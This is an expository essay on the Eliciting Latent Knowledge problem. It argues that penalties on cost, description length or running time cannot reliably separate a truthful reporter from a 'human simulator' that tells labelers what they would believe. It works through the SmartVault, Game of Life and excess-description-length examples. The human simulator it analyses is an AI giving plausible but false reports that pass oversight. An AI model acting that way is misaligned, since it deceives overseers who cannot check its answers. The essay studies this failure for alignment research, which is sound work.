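# Why cheap elicitation fails to separate truthful reporters from human simulators

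## A model that knows more than its labelers, and two ways it can answer them

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. A trained model often has latent knowledge, meaning information it relies on that never appears in its ordinary output. The problem is to train the model to report this information truthfully, even when no person can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

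The central difficulty in ARC's report is that training can produce either a component that reports what the model has worked out or one that predicts what a human would say. Both give the same answers on every question that humans can check, and the component that predicts human answers may take no more effort to obtain than the truthful one. This is a problem for defining what a model knows as whatever someone can get out of it with little effort.

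### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and moving machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system's core is the *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from human raters or a model trained to imitate them.

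People can follow some of these action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and then a rater has only the footage to judge by. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, gives a simple example of how this can go wrong, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one. The rater sees a diamond and approves. Because the search selects for good-looking footage, a plan that ends this way scores as well as one that protects the diamond.

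Christiano and colleagues say that more cameras would help. They do not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might get around any given set of sensors, and because owners who keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system are already in a bad position.

The predictor is a better source of information. It correctly forecast that the picture would stay the same while the diamond left the room. To do that reliably, it must represent the photograph on the lens in some form in its internal computation. ARC therefore adds a second output component, the *reporter*, which shares that computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

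The reporter's training data is limited to what humans can label, and on hard cases their labels would often be wrong. ARC's baseline is to collect labels only on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and people can label what happened with confidence. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer truthfully on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and putting it into words may be the most natural way to answer.

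### What each reporter computes

To test whether the hope is safe, ARC assumes that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each node carries the probabilities of its possible values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means using the known values of some nodes to calculate the probabilities of every other node's values. The predictor sets the nodes for the footage so far and the action sequence, infers the rest of the net, and reads off the nodes for future footage.

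ARC assumes that the human labeler also reasons with a Bayes net, but a different one from the predictor's. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. This difference in concepts is an *ontology mismatch*. This one is easy to bridge with a short procedure that finds the diamond among the points and checks which human category its location falls in. Other mismatches may be much harder to bridge. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" ones, in which the predictor's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and people have no good language for them.

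Now suppose the action sequence allows the theft with the photograph. The predictor's inferred nodes represent a photograph on the lens, nothing on the pedestal, and a diamond in the robber's bag. From these it computes footage of a diamond on a pedestal. Someone asks the reporter whether the diamond is still there.

The *direct translator* fills in the human's net with what the human ought to believe. It reads the position nodes, finds the diamond in the bag, sets the human location node to "in a robber's pack" and answers "No".

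The *human simulator* takes only the footage so far, the action sequence and the predictor's predicted footage. It runs the human's own inference on them to fill in the human's net with what a person would believe after watching. Suppose that person gives a hidden swap a chance of one in a thousand. The footage would look the same with or without a swap, so watching it leaves the person still 99.9 percent sure that the diamond is safe, and the human simulator answers "Yes".

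Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) has a formula for the human side of this. An idealized human answers a question *q* after seeing observations *ω* as follows:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*))

Here *s* is a possible course of events in the human's model of the world, O(*s*) is what the camera would show if *s* took place, and Answer turns a probability distribution over these courses of events into words. The human simulator evaluates this expression on the footage that the predictor forecasts. The direct translator instead evaluates Answer(*q*, T(*z*)), where *z* is the predictor's inferred internal state and T is the correct translation into human concepts. The two differ only in the distribution they pass to Answer.

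| Case | Footage | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly covers the lens and takes it | Obvious tampering | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the swap perfectly and takes it | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

The top two rows are the kind of case used in training. A person can tell from the footage and the actions what happened, so inferring the answer from the footage gives the same result as translating the predictor's state. This holds for every training question, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted only questions like these. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The bottom row would separate them, but nobody can label it correctly. ARC's *ELK prize results*, on a contest for proposed solutions, compares the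 top row with the bottom one. The footage is identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds.

The match depends on error-free labels. If a labeler makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the truthful reporter. By September 2016 Yudkowsky had described this problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, with the example of a person who presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. One day she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on display. Explaining that label takes a model of the labeler and her surroundings, because no fact about strawberries accounts for it. Yudkowsky concluded that for a sufficiently capable AI, the best predictor of the labels will always involve modeling the person who gives them. Christiano applied this worry to question answering in several 2021 posts. A comment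 under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that wording alone may also favor the human simulator, because many sentences answer a question correctly and picking the one a human would write takes a fairly good model of that human.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside. They see several plausible ways to reduce or tolerate them, such as penalizing a reporter only when its answer is unambiguously worse than an alternative. They regard it as a more fundamental obstacle that the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

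### Knowledge as cheap elicitation

When two reporters fit the data equally well, something else has to choose between them, and cost is the obvious candidate. Elicitation is cheap when it takes little to get from a finished predictor to a working reporter. "Little" can refer to several quantities:

- description length, the number of bits or parameters it takes to write the reporter down when the predictor is already available;
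- running time, the computation the reporter performs to answer a question;
- labels, the number of human-labeled examples it takes to train the reporter;
- training steps, the number of small parameter adjustments before the reporter answers well.

Under the cost-based definition of knowledge, a model knows the answers to a class of questions if some reporter with access to the model's internal state can answer them correctly using few resources. The limit on resources has to be well below what it would take to find the answers without the model. Otherwise, a reporter that worked out the answers itself would count as proof that the model knew them. The definition is attractive because it needs no theory of belief, allows for degrees of knowledge, and seems to turn a philosophical question into a measurement. But it requires the reporter to answer correctly, and in the cases that matter nobody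 can check that. In practice, a researcher has to choose the reporter that uses the fewest resources while matching the answers that can be checked, and that may be the human simulator.

ARC did not define knowledge this way, or formally at all. Christiano and colleagues instead list features that together suggest strongly that a model gave answer A while knowing that another answer, A′, was better:

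- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, such as where the diamond is, both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
- The thing in question has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The model can predict how people talk about the concepts involved, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where the human could judge the matter, if doing so lowered its loss.
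- The thing in question matters to the model's original task, so that the best output would have been different had the facts been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing in question, and this tracking is what lowers the model's loss.
- In the case at hand, because of that same feature, the model does much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have done if A had been the better answer.

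The photograph case fits this list well. The diamond's location is a plain fact, "there" and "gone" are clearly different, and the predictor forecasts the footage correctly only because its computation tracks the tampering. The human doesn't need to understand how the theft worked. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the report, Cotra explained that a robber may use technology beyond anyone's comprehension, as long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

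Christiano and colleagues do not offer the list as a definition. A model might know something without meeting every item, and they can imagine a case that meets them all and still does not look like knowledge, which people would then have to debate. The list also sets no limit on how complex the translation into human terms can be. A feature could track the diamond perfectly, and every good forecast could depend on it, even if the translation took more bits to write down than the predictor itself. ARC's criteria would count this as knowledge, unlike a definition based on description length.

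ARC also requires a solution to use about as much computation as training and running the original model, since otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it. Several of the proposed solutions add a penalty for complexity or computation to the training loss, in the hope that the truthful reporter will be simpler or need less computation.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tests each proposal on paper, as a game between two roles. The *builder* proposes a training strategy. The *breaker* describes a situation in which it might fail, and the builder says what a good reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the counterexample is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker looks for another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

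The SmartVault story is one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy questions, and the breaker supplied two different Bayes nets. The builder hoped this training would produce the direct translator, but the breaker replied that it could produce the human simulator instead.

A counterexample of this kind only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real model will reason purely by inference in a large Bayes net, but they argue that some predictor might reason that way at least some of the time, and that a sound strategy should work if it did. They also see no reason why a messier predictor would be easier to get honest answers from, though this is a judgment that the report does not derive. They set such a strict standard because methods that work on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find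 replacements.

So a successful counterexample shows that a strategy can fail for some possible predictor, but not how likely it is to fail on an actual model. In the baseline case, the report says only that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find". Gradient descent is the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss. Repeated counterexamples also don't prove that the problem has no solution. After finding counterexamples to every strategy in the report, Christiano still put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

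## Why low cost cannot tell the two reporters apart

Cost can choose the direct translator over the human simulator only if the translator is the cheaper of the two. The argument that this can fail has four steps:

1. The translator and the simulator give the same answer to every labeled question, so they have the same training loss.
2. The simulator's cost depends on the labeler. It needs the labeler's model of the world, a procedure for inference in that model, and a way to read the predicted footage. A bigger predictor adds nothing to this list.
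3. The translator's cost depends on the predictor as well, and it can rise as the ontology mismatch widens.
4. So for some predictors the translator costs more than the simulator, and any cost limit high enough to allow the translator also allows the simulator.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the translator can keep getting more complex. If the SmartVault predictor spreads the diamond's location over millions of variables that match no human category, the procedure that recovers it could be very long. Christiano and colleagues see "no obvious upper bound" on how complicated the translator could become as the predictor grows, and they work through one case with the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. They do not prove that the complexity grows without limit.

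Choosing a better limit does not help. Suppose, for example, that the simulator always takes 100 million bits to write down. For a small predictor, the translator takes 10 million bits, so a limit of 50 million allows only the translator. For a much larger predictor, the translator takes a billion bits. The old limit now excludes it, and raising the limit to a billion allows both. Any limit that allows this translator also allows the simulator, so the developer cannot fix the problem by picking a new limit for each predictor.

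A limit can fall in four places relative to the two costs:

| Where the limit falls | Reporters within it | Answer when a thief has hidden the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below both costs | Neither | None, so the model appears not to know |
| Between them, translator cheaper | Translator | "No, the diamond is gone" |
| Between them, simulator cheaper | Simulator | "Yes, the diamond is there" |
| Above both costs | Both | Depends on which one training finds |

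A developer can recognize the top row because training within the limit fails to match the labels. In every other row, training produces a reporter that matches all the labels. To know which row applies, the developer would have to know how high a limit the translator requires, and nobody can measure that without first having a translator and being able to recognize it.

It also matters how much simpler and faster human simulation is than direct translation. The Alignment Research Center states some of its counterexamples on the condition that the gap is large. Some contestants for the ELK prize proposed to catch simulators by checking how easily the reporter could be turned into a general predictor of human behavior. A simulator with deliberately scrambled inner workings would pass this check, and if the gap is large enough, it could still be simpler and faster than the translator.

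### Cheap enough, cheapest, and too expensive

People use low cost as a test of knowledge in three ways, which fail differently.

The "cheap enough" test, which is the cost-based definition of knowledge, claims only that a correct reporter exists within the limit. When both reporters are within the limit, the claim is true because the translator is one of them, but a developer who trains a reporter may still end up with the simulator. The test could therefore be a reasonable definition of knowledge without providing a way to extract it.

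The "cheapest wins" test selects the lowest-cost reporter that fits the labels, with no fixed limit on cost. A regularizer implements it by adding a cost penalty to the training loss. With error-free labels, the two reporters have the same question-answering loss, so the penalty decides between them, and it selects the translator only if the translator has the lower cost. If the simulator has the lower cost, a heavier penalty only strengthens the preference for the simulator.

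The "expensive, so not known" test infers ignorance from high cost, which is sometimes right. The alignment researcher Abram Demski imagines someone who owns a book describing an extremely fast sorting algorithm. In a practical sense, this person knows how to write the algorithm, because they can look it up when they need it. Someone with an encrypted copy does not, even though it contains the same information.

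Unlike the owner of the encrypted book, the SmartVault predictor uses the diamond's location to forecast the footage. A limit on the resources used for elicitation does not distinguish between the two cases.

### What a cheap simulator reveals

A small human simulator does show that a small program can work out what a labeler would say from the predictor's output. If the predictor already models people well, perhaps because it learned from their writing, the simulator may be able to reuse that model and be even smaller. Christiano and colleagues raise a related worry that, as language models reach and pass human ability, it may become harder to tell whether their words explain their own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

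A reporter is a function that takes the predictor's internal state and returns an answer. The translator's answer depends on where the diamond is, and the simulator's depends on what a labeler would conclude. Both can return the sentence "The diamond is on the pedestal". A low cost means that the function is easy to obtain, but it doesn't show which fact the answers track. The labels don't show this either, because the labeler's conclusion matches the diamond's location in every labeled case.

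A test that requires correct answers can also fail an honest reporter. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. When the predictor is wrong, an honest reporter gives a false answer and fails the test. They prove that, in suitable environments, the two notions coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, so this problem matters less for the very capable models that ELK is mainly about. A human simulator is neither truthful nor honest when a thief fools the labeler.

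### A measure of elicitation effort

Researchers have since developed more exact measures of elicitation effort. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) ask whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. They argue that a little data and computation may be enough if the model already had the ability.

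Their measure, excess description length (EDL), treats prediction as compression. A model that gives the right label a high probability needs few bits to encode it. Take the model's bits for each label just before it trains on that label, and add these up over all *n* labels. Then subtract the bits that the final model would need for *n* fresh examples of the same kind:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* · L_test(θ*)

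Here ℓ is the number of bits for label *yᵢ* given input *xᵢ*, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before it has seen that example, θ* is the final model, and L_test is its average number of bits per fresh example. Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions. The first ten labels take one bit each and the other ninety take 0.1 bits each, for a total of 19 bits. The final model needs 0.1 bits per fresh question, or 10 bits for 100 questions. The EDL is the difference, 9 bits, so training added very little information.

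This number would be the same for a run that ended in the translator and one that ended in the simulator if both had the same losses along the way. EDL uses fresh examples from the training distribution, so hard cases never enter the calculation. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves the average loss by about π · Δ. When nobody can label the hidden thefts, the test set contains none of them, so the measured benefit of getting them right is zero.

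In one of their simplified models, a learner has several candidate rules and sees an example that only one of them fits. That example identifies the correct rule, even though its label may carry only one bit. They use this to explain why a few examples can greatly improve a model that "already has the capability", since the examples only have to indicate which ability to apply. Now suppose the two candidate rules are "translate the predictor's state" and "say what the labeler would say". Both rules fit every example that a human can label, so a learner that starts out undecided between them will remain undecided even after a million labels.

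Donoway and colleagues state that the information EDL counts is "not semantic", and that the result depends on the training algorithm, so a different learning rate can give a different number for the same model and data. Neither point is a problem for their own question. A tester can check whether a model writes working code after ten examples by running the code, and if it works, the low effort is good evidence that the model already had the ability. ELK concerns answers that nobody can check in this way.

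### Whether the translator's cost has a ceiling

The main reply to the cost argument is to deny that the translator's computation can grow without limit. Demski pointed out that if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex to compute, no training method will solve ELK. He suggested looking for a definition of knowledge that limits how complex the translator can be.

At the hardest level, a predictor counts as knowing everything that someone could infer from its internal activity. This standard is too demanding, because if the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to know how they will fall, even if the predictor never computed that.

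The middle level counts only what a reporter can compute from the predictor's activity at reasonable cost. Demski's provisional definition takes a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and returns two yes-or-no values. One says whether the program can settle the question in this case, and the other gives the answer. If the program has length *K* and runs for time *T*, the model has "L-knowledge" of the answer when

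*K* + log *T* < *L*

and the program reports that it can settle the question. With lengths in bits and logarithms to base 2, a 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 1,020. The option to decline is there because otherwise the program would have to be right in every situation. Demski could not simply ask for a program that is right in one particular case either, because one of two trivial programs, "always print yes" and "always print no", would always qualify. He acknowledged that a program could still cheat by recognizing a single situation and declining all others. He thought it safe for the definition to include too much, but it was not obvious to him that everything worth calling knowledge would pass it.

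At the easiest level, the predictor must also know what it knows. Someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but predicts its behavior exactly as a chemist would, in some sense knows the chemistry without knowing that they do. Demski had no formal version of this level. It was attractive because it might limit how hard the translator is to find, which matters because a program that needs little compute to run can still be very hard to find.

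Christiano replied with a criterion from ARC's list, that a model knows a fact only when using it lowers the model's loss. He agreed that this was not well defined and called it the main gap in the statement of ELK. But it gave him some hope of a bound on the translator:

cost of translator ≤ cost of the part of the predictor in use + a term that depends only on the human's model

He distinguished this from a fixed ceiling, because even if the translator always had, say, 0.1 percent of the predictor's complexity, it would still become arbitrarily complex as the predictor did. He hoped that training the two together would then not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

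If this bound holds, it answers Demski's worry that ARC might be asking for something intractable. It also corrects the "expensive, so not known" test, because a limit that grows with the predictor would no longer rule out knowledge merely because the translation is long. But it would not guarantee that the translator is shorter than the simulator. Take the invented simulator of 100 million bits. With Christiano's 0.1 percent, a predictor of 10 billion bits gives a translator of 10 million bits, which is shorter than the simulator. A predictor of a trillion bits gives a translator of a billion bits, which is ten times as long as the simulator. The simulator is the shorter of the two whenever the predictor exceeds 100 billion bits.

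A limit equal to the bound would also be too loose, because a reporter as complex as the whole predictor could work out the answers without using the predictor.

Defending the "cheapest wins" test requires showing that the translator costs less than the simulator however large the predictor grows. This could be true if capable models develop concepts close to human ones. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible for today's language models, but think it equally possible that some of the models' thinking is alien and has no short explanation.

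### A possible failure and a likely one

The cost argument is about what could happen with some predictor. Whether present models behave this way is an empirical question that the formal results so far do not settle.

Friedl and colleagues prove one of these results using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how events, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. They assume that an evaluator rewards the agent for answers that match the evaluator's best guess, and that this guess is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. They show that a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, which are all accurate. It may learn to recognize correct code or to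 predict the engineer's verdict, and these give different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This theorem covers only methods that do not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well, and a cost penalty is a way of favoring one. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a penalty could pick out the honest agent, a question that ARC's counterexamples address. It also assumes that developers and agent share the same set of variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. Correct labels can thus fail to determine the reporter even when human and model use the same concepts. The argument against cost penalties also requires a mismatch large enough that translating the model's concepts costs more than simulating the human.

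The word "may" in the theorem does not indicate how likely the outcome is, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ELK could be easy in practice and that the mismatch they describe might never arise. They also find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing models, though they do not measure it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence, some of it from probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations), that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. This evidence supports the premise that models have knowledge to elicit, but does not show which reporter is easier to elicit.

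A direct test would train a reporter on easy questions and then score it on hard ones whose answers the experimenters secretly know. Truthful answers to the hard questions would be encouraging evidence about that model and others like it, but they would not refute the worst-case argument. With a larger predictor, the human simulator could still need fewer resources than the truthful reporter.

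## Counting cost as length of description

The most direct way to let cost choose between the reporters is to penalize the longer one. The developer trains on the same labeled questions as before, but now minimizes a sum:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ · *R*

Here *R* measures the reporter's complexity, and λ sets how heavily it counts. In the pseudocode from Christiano and colleagues, λ is 0.1 and *R* is the squared norm of the reporter's weights, the sum of the squares of all its adjustable numbers. A good answer gets a loss of zero, and both reporters answer every training question well, so only their penalties differ. If the direct translator had a squared norm of 200 and the human simulator 300 (invented figures), their totals would be 20 and 30, and training would favor the translator.

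If the multiplier λ is too large, a reporter with almost no weights that answers "Yes" to everything can beat both the truthful reporter and the human simulator, because the penalty it avoids outweighs the labels it gets wrong. The squared norm is only a rough stand-in for length. A hundred parallel weights of 0.01 have the same combined effect as a single weight of 1, but their squared norm is 0.01 instead of 1, so the measure depends on the network's layout as well as on what the network computes. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the norm is the most realistic choice. They mention early stopping, which ends training before the loss has levelled off, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They leave the choice open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially every measure of this kind.

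### Why a length penalty looks promising

A human simulator has to contain the labeler's whole model of the world. To work out what a person would conclude about the diamond, it needs to represent that thieves carry bags, that a picture can cover a lens, that gems do not evaporate, and how these facts relate to one another. The translator needs only one rule for each human concept, to find that concept in the predictor's state. These rules ought to take less space to describe than the concepts together with all the relationships among them.

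A variant of the penalty widens this advantage. The developer trains a separate small reporter for each kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds, or even for one exact question. The translator then shrinks to the rules for a few concepts, while the simulator hardly shrinks, because a person's judgment about the diamond can draw on anything the person knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that even a reporter for a single question would be useful, because once the developer trusts it, they can train a general reporter under the condition that it agrees with the narrow one.

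### A predictor that outgrows its labelers

The counterexample is a predictor so large that the translator's description is no longer shorter than the simulator's. The simulator's description stays the same length as the predictor grows, but the translator's rules refer to the predictor's variables and may get longer as variables are added.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many people are in a room. If the predictor models rigid bodies, the translator can find the people fairly easily. If the predictor models molecules, the translator must specify which arrangements of molecules make up a person. Atoms add another layer of translation, and fields another, while the simulator keeps answering from the footage with the same human model. At some depth the translator becomes a longer program than the simulator, even if it answers only this one question.

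They concede that the example is unrealistic and that nobody could extend it forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But it only needs to extend to the point where the two lengths cross.

### The Game of Life, worked through

Christiano and colleagues restate their argument in the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, to show that the argument still holds in a world where every part has an exact definition. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

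The people in this world cannot see cells. They see only counts of live cells in squares of 1,000 by 1,000. From these counts they have built up a short list of object types and rules of thumb for how each one behaves:

| Type | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Any number | Swells and shrinks at random | Any collision |
| Stable | Any number | Stays put | Active, on 10% of steps |
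| A | 4 | Stays put | Active, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Swings back and forth | Active, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Travels diagonally at speed 1 | Active, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Travels straight at speed 2 | Active, on 0.1% of steps |

The first two types cover whatever the people cannot make sense of. Type D is the glider, a five-cell pattern that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. If a D is at position (4, 10) at step 30, people expect it at (5, 11) at step 34.

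The predictor has learned the true rules, and its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. It rules out every history that contradicts the counts so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to forecast future counts. A person reasons the same way, but over histories of objects instead of cells.

To keep the comparison simple, every question has the form "What is the probability that this place contains this object at this time?" The direct translator then comes down to a few lines:

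```
translator(object, place, time):
    pattern = cells_of(object)
    answer = 0
    for each world in predictor_beliefs:
        if world shows pattern at place and time:
            answer += probability(world)
    return answer
```

The human simulator is a little longer on the page:

```
simulator(object, place, time):
    answer = 0
    for each world in predictor_beliefs:
        counts = visible_counts(world)
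        for each story in human_beliefs(counts):
            if story has object at place and time:
                answer += probability(world) * probability(story)
    return answer
```

The translator and the simulator give different answers in the following invented case. After a collision, one square holds exactly five live cells. They could form a glider or a small pattern that never moves, and the count stays at five either way until a glider leaves the square. The predictor, which can trace the collision cell by cell, gives the glider a probability of 0.9. A person who sees only the counts uses the rules of thumb and gives it 0.2. Asked whether the square contains a D, the translator finds the glider pattern in worlds with a total probability of 0.9 and answers 0.9. The simulator extracts the same counts from both kinds of world, so it computes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 and answers 0.2.

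Nearly all the lines in these programs stay short however large the objects are. The exceptions are `cells_of`, which must store the cell pattern behind each human word, and `human_beliefs`, which must store the rules in the table. The comparison of lengths therefore depends on these two.

If the objects grow, so that what people call a D is a vast machine of cells that still drifts along the diagonal, the rule "travels diagonally at speed 1" stays the same length. Only the number for the machine's size gets longer, and writing a number *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. But `cells_of` must record whether each cell in the pattern is alive or dead, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells.

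Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five object types of *n* cells each, that each cell costs one bit, and that the human model takes 50,000 bits. The translator's patterns then take 5*n* bits:

| Cells per object (*n*) | Translator's patterns | Human model in the simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 bits | 50,000 bits | Translator |
| 1,000 | 5,000 bits | 50,000 bits | Translator |
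| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 50,000 bits | Neither |
| 100,000 | 500,000 bits | 50,000 bits | Simulator |

The two lengths cross at *n* = 10,000. The human model grows a little, but writing down five sizes of around 100,000 takes fewer than 100 bits. Training one reporter per question only moves the crossing to a larger *n*. A truthful reporter asked only about gliders stores one pattern of *n* bits, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model, so the lengths cross at *n* = 50,000.

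None of the types A to E in the first table has more than 13 live cells, and a length penalty would easily choose the translator for questions about objects this small. The counterexample also depends on two assumptions about large objects. One is that people keep tracking only a few coarse facts about each. If bigger objects behaved in more complicated ways that people noticed, the human model would get longer too. The other is that the patterns have no short description. A pattern of 10,000 cells that repeats a small motif might take only a few hundred bits to describe. So might a pattern that the rules of the game produce from a small starting arrangement, since the translator could store the arrangement and run the rules. In a builder-and-breaker game, the breaker can assume the patterns are irregular, but someone estimating the danger for a real system would want to know how regular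 its concepts are.

A short translation can also be hard to find. In Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), scientists who see only two sensors guess that some object travels between them, and they train a model that simulates the grid internally. The translation of "glider" into that model is a pattern of just five cells, but the scientists do not know it. A length penalty favors a short translator once training finds it, but does not affect whether training finds it.

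### The same count for running time

Christiano and colleagues also compare the two reporters by computation time. The translator's slowest step is checking whether a stretch of grid matches the stored pattern. It has to look at every cell in the stretch, so the time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. For the simulator, the slowest step is checking which histories of objects fit the counts. They assume that people's observations get correspondingly coarser as objects get larger, so that a person in a world of huge gliders counts cells in huge squares. The time needed to compare histories with counts then grows more slowly than the number of cells, and for large enough objects the simulator is faster as well as shorter to describe.

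This holds only for growth in the number of cells. Listing every history of objects that fits the counts may take an enormous amount of time even when *n* is small, and even if that time barely rises with *n*. The running times would then cross only at object sizes that nobody would ever encounter. Whether a penalty on computation time can exploit this is a separate question from description length.

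### Keeping a translator by small updates

One way to answer the growth argument is to accept that the final translator may be much longer than the simulator and try to keep training from comparing their lengths. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for versions of this idea in the ELK contest. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals it thought got past every counterexample it had listed by then, so a prize did not mean a proposal solved the problem.

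The developer trains a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each, R₁, R₂, …, R_N. The developer penalizes the length of the change from one reporter to the next, not the total length of each reporter. The first predictor is so simple that translating its state is the shortest way to answer questions, so R₁ should be a translator. Each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, and so does its translation. Switching to a human simulator adds at least the length of the human model, which is fixed. If the steps are small enough, updating the translator always adds less length than switching.

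In the invented Game of Life example, suppose the predictor's objects grow from 1,000 cells to 100,000 in steps of 200 cells. Each step adds 5 × 200 = 1,000 bits to the translator, while switching to the simulator would take 50,000 bits, so the translator is kept through all 495 steps. By the end it is ten times as long as the simulator. The updates total 495,000 bits, far more than one switch would have taken, but at each step the comparison is only between 1,000 bits and 50,000. The Alignment Research Center links the proposal to a hope that it finds common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest takes only small changes.

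The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one way is to update every cell and another is to track gliders as whole objects, with perhaps nothing useful in between. The predictor can still change smoothly, for example by combining 99 percent of the old method's forecast with 1 percent of the new one's and then shifting the weights little by little. The translator cannot, because the new method has its own internal variables and needs its own translation. While the new method carries little weight, the reporter loses little by ignoring it. Once the reporter needs the new translation, it has to add all of it at once. If that translation takes 500,000 bits and a human simulator takes 50,000, the shorter update is to keep the old translator for the old method and add a simulator for the new one.

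Such a reporter would answer honestly about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and say what a labeler would think about everything else. It may be harder to catch than a plain simulator, because it would pass any check that happens to test only what the predictor represents in the old way.

A defender can answer that a predictor might combine the two methods. It might simulate most of the grid with gliders, switch to cells in a region where detail matters, and contain its own procedure for turning gliders into cells, which the reporter could then build on. The Alignment Research Center replies that in the hard cases, translation already takes a longer description than either method of prediction. In those cases, the predictor would gain more from using the same bits to improve the new method, until it replaced the old one, than from learning to convert between them.

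This reply is persuasive about what a predictor could do, but it is weaker as a forecast about gradient descent, because gradient descent usually builds up an ability through many small changes. The counterexample needs the new method to arrive more or less complete. If the method developed piece by piece, with each piece useful from the start, the reporter could translate it piece by piece too, and the small-update argument would hold.

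### How long translation is in present networks

Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that translation might already be complex for the neural networks of the time. Since then, researchers have looked for familiar concepts inside language models, and much of what they found is surprisingly simple.

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis. At each layer a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and such a list picks out a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. According to the hypothesis, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents it, concepts correspond to directions in this space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one way to write this down. If the layer currently represents concepts C₁ to C_n, and each concept has its own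 vector emb(C_i), then the layer's state *h* is their sum:

*h* = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(C_n)

When this holds, a reader for one concept can be very short. It multiplies each number in the layer by a stored weight, adds up the results, and outputs "Yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, 16-bit weights take about 65,500 bits. A model with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes 160 billion bits, so the reader is less than a millionth of the model's length. These sizes are illustrative but not far from those of real systems, and they make the reader far shorter than a translator that rivals its predictor in length.

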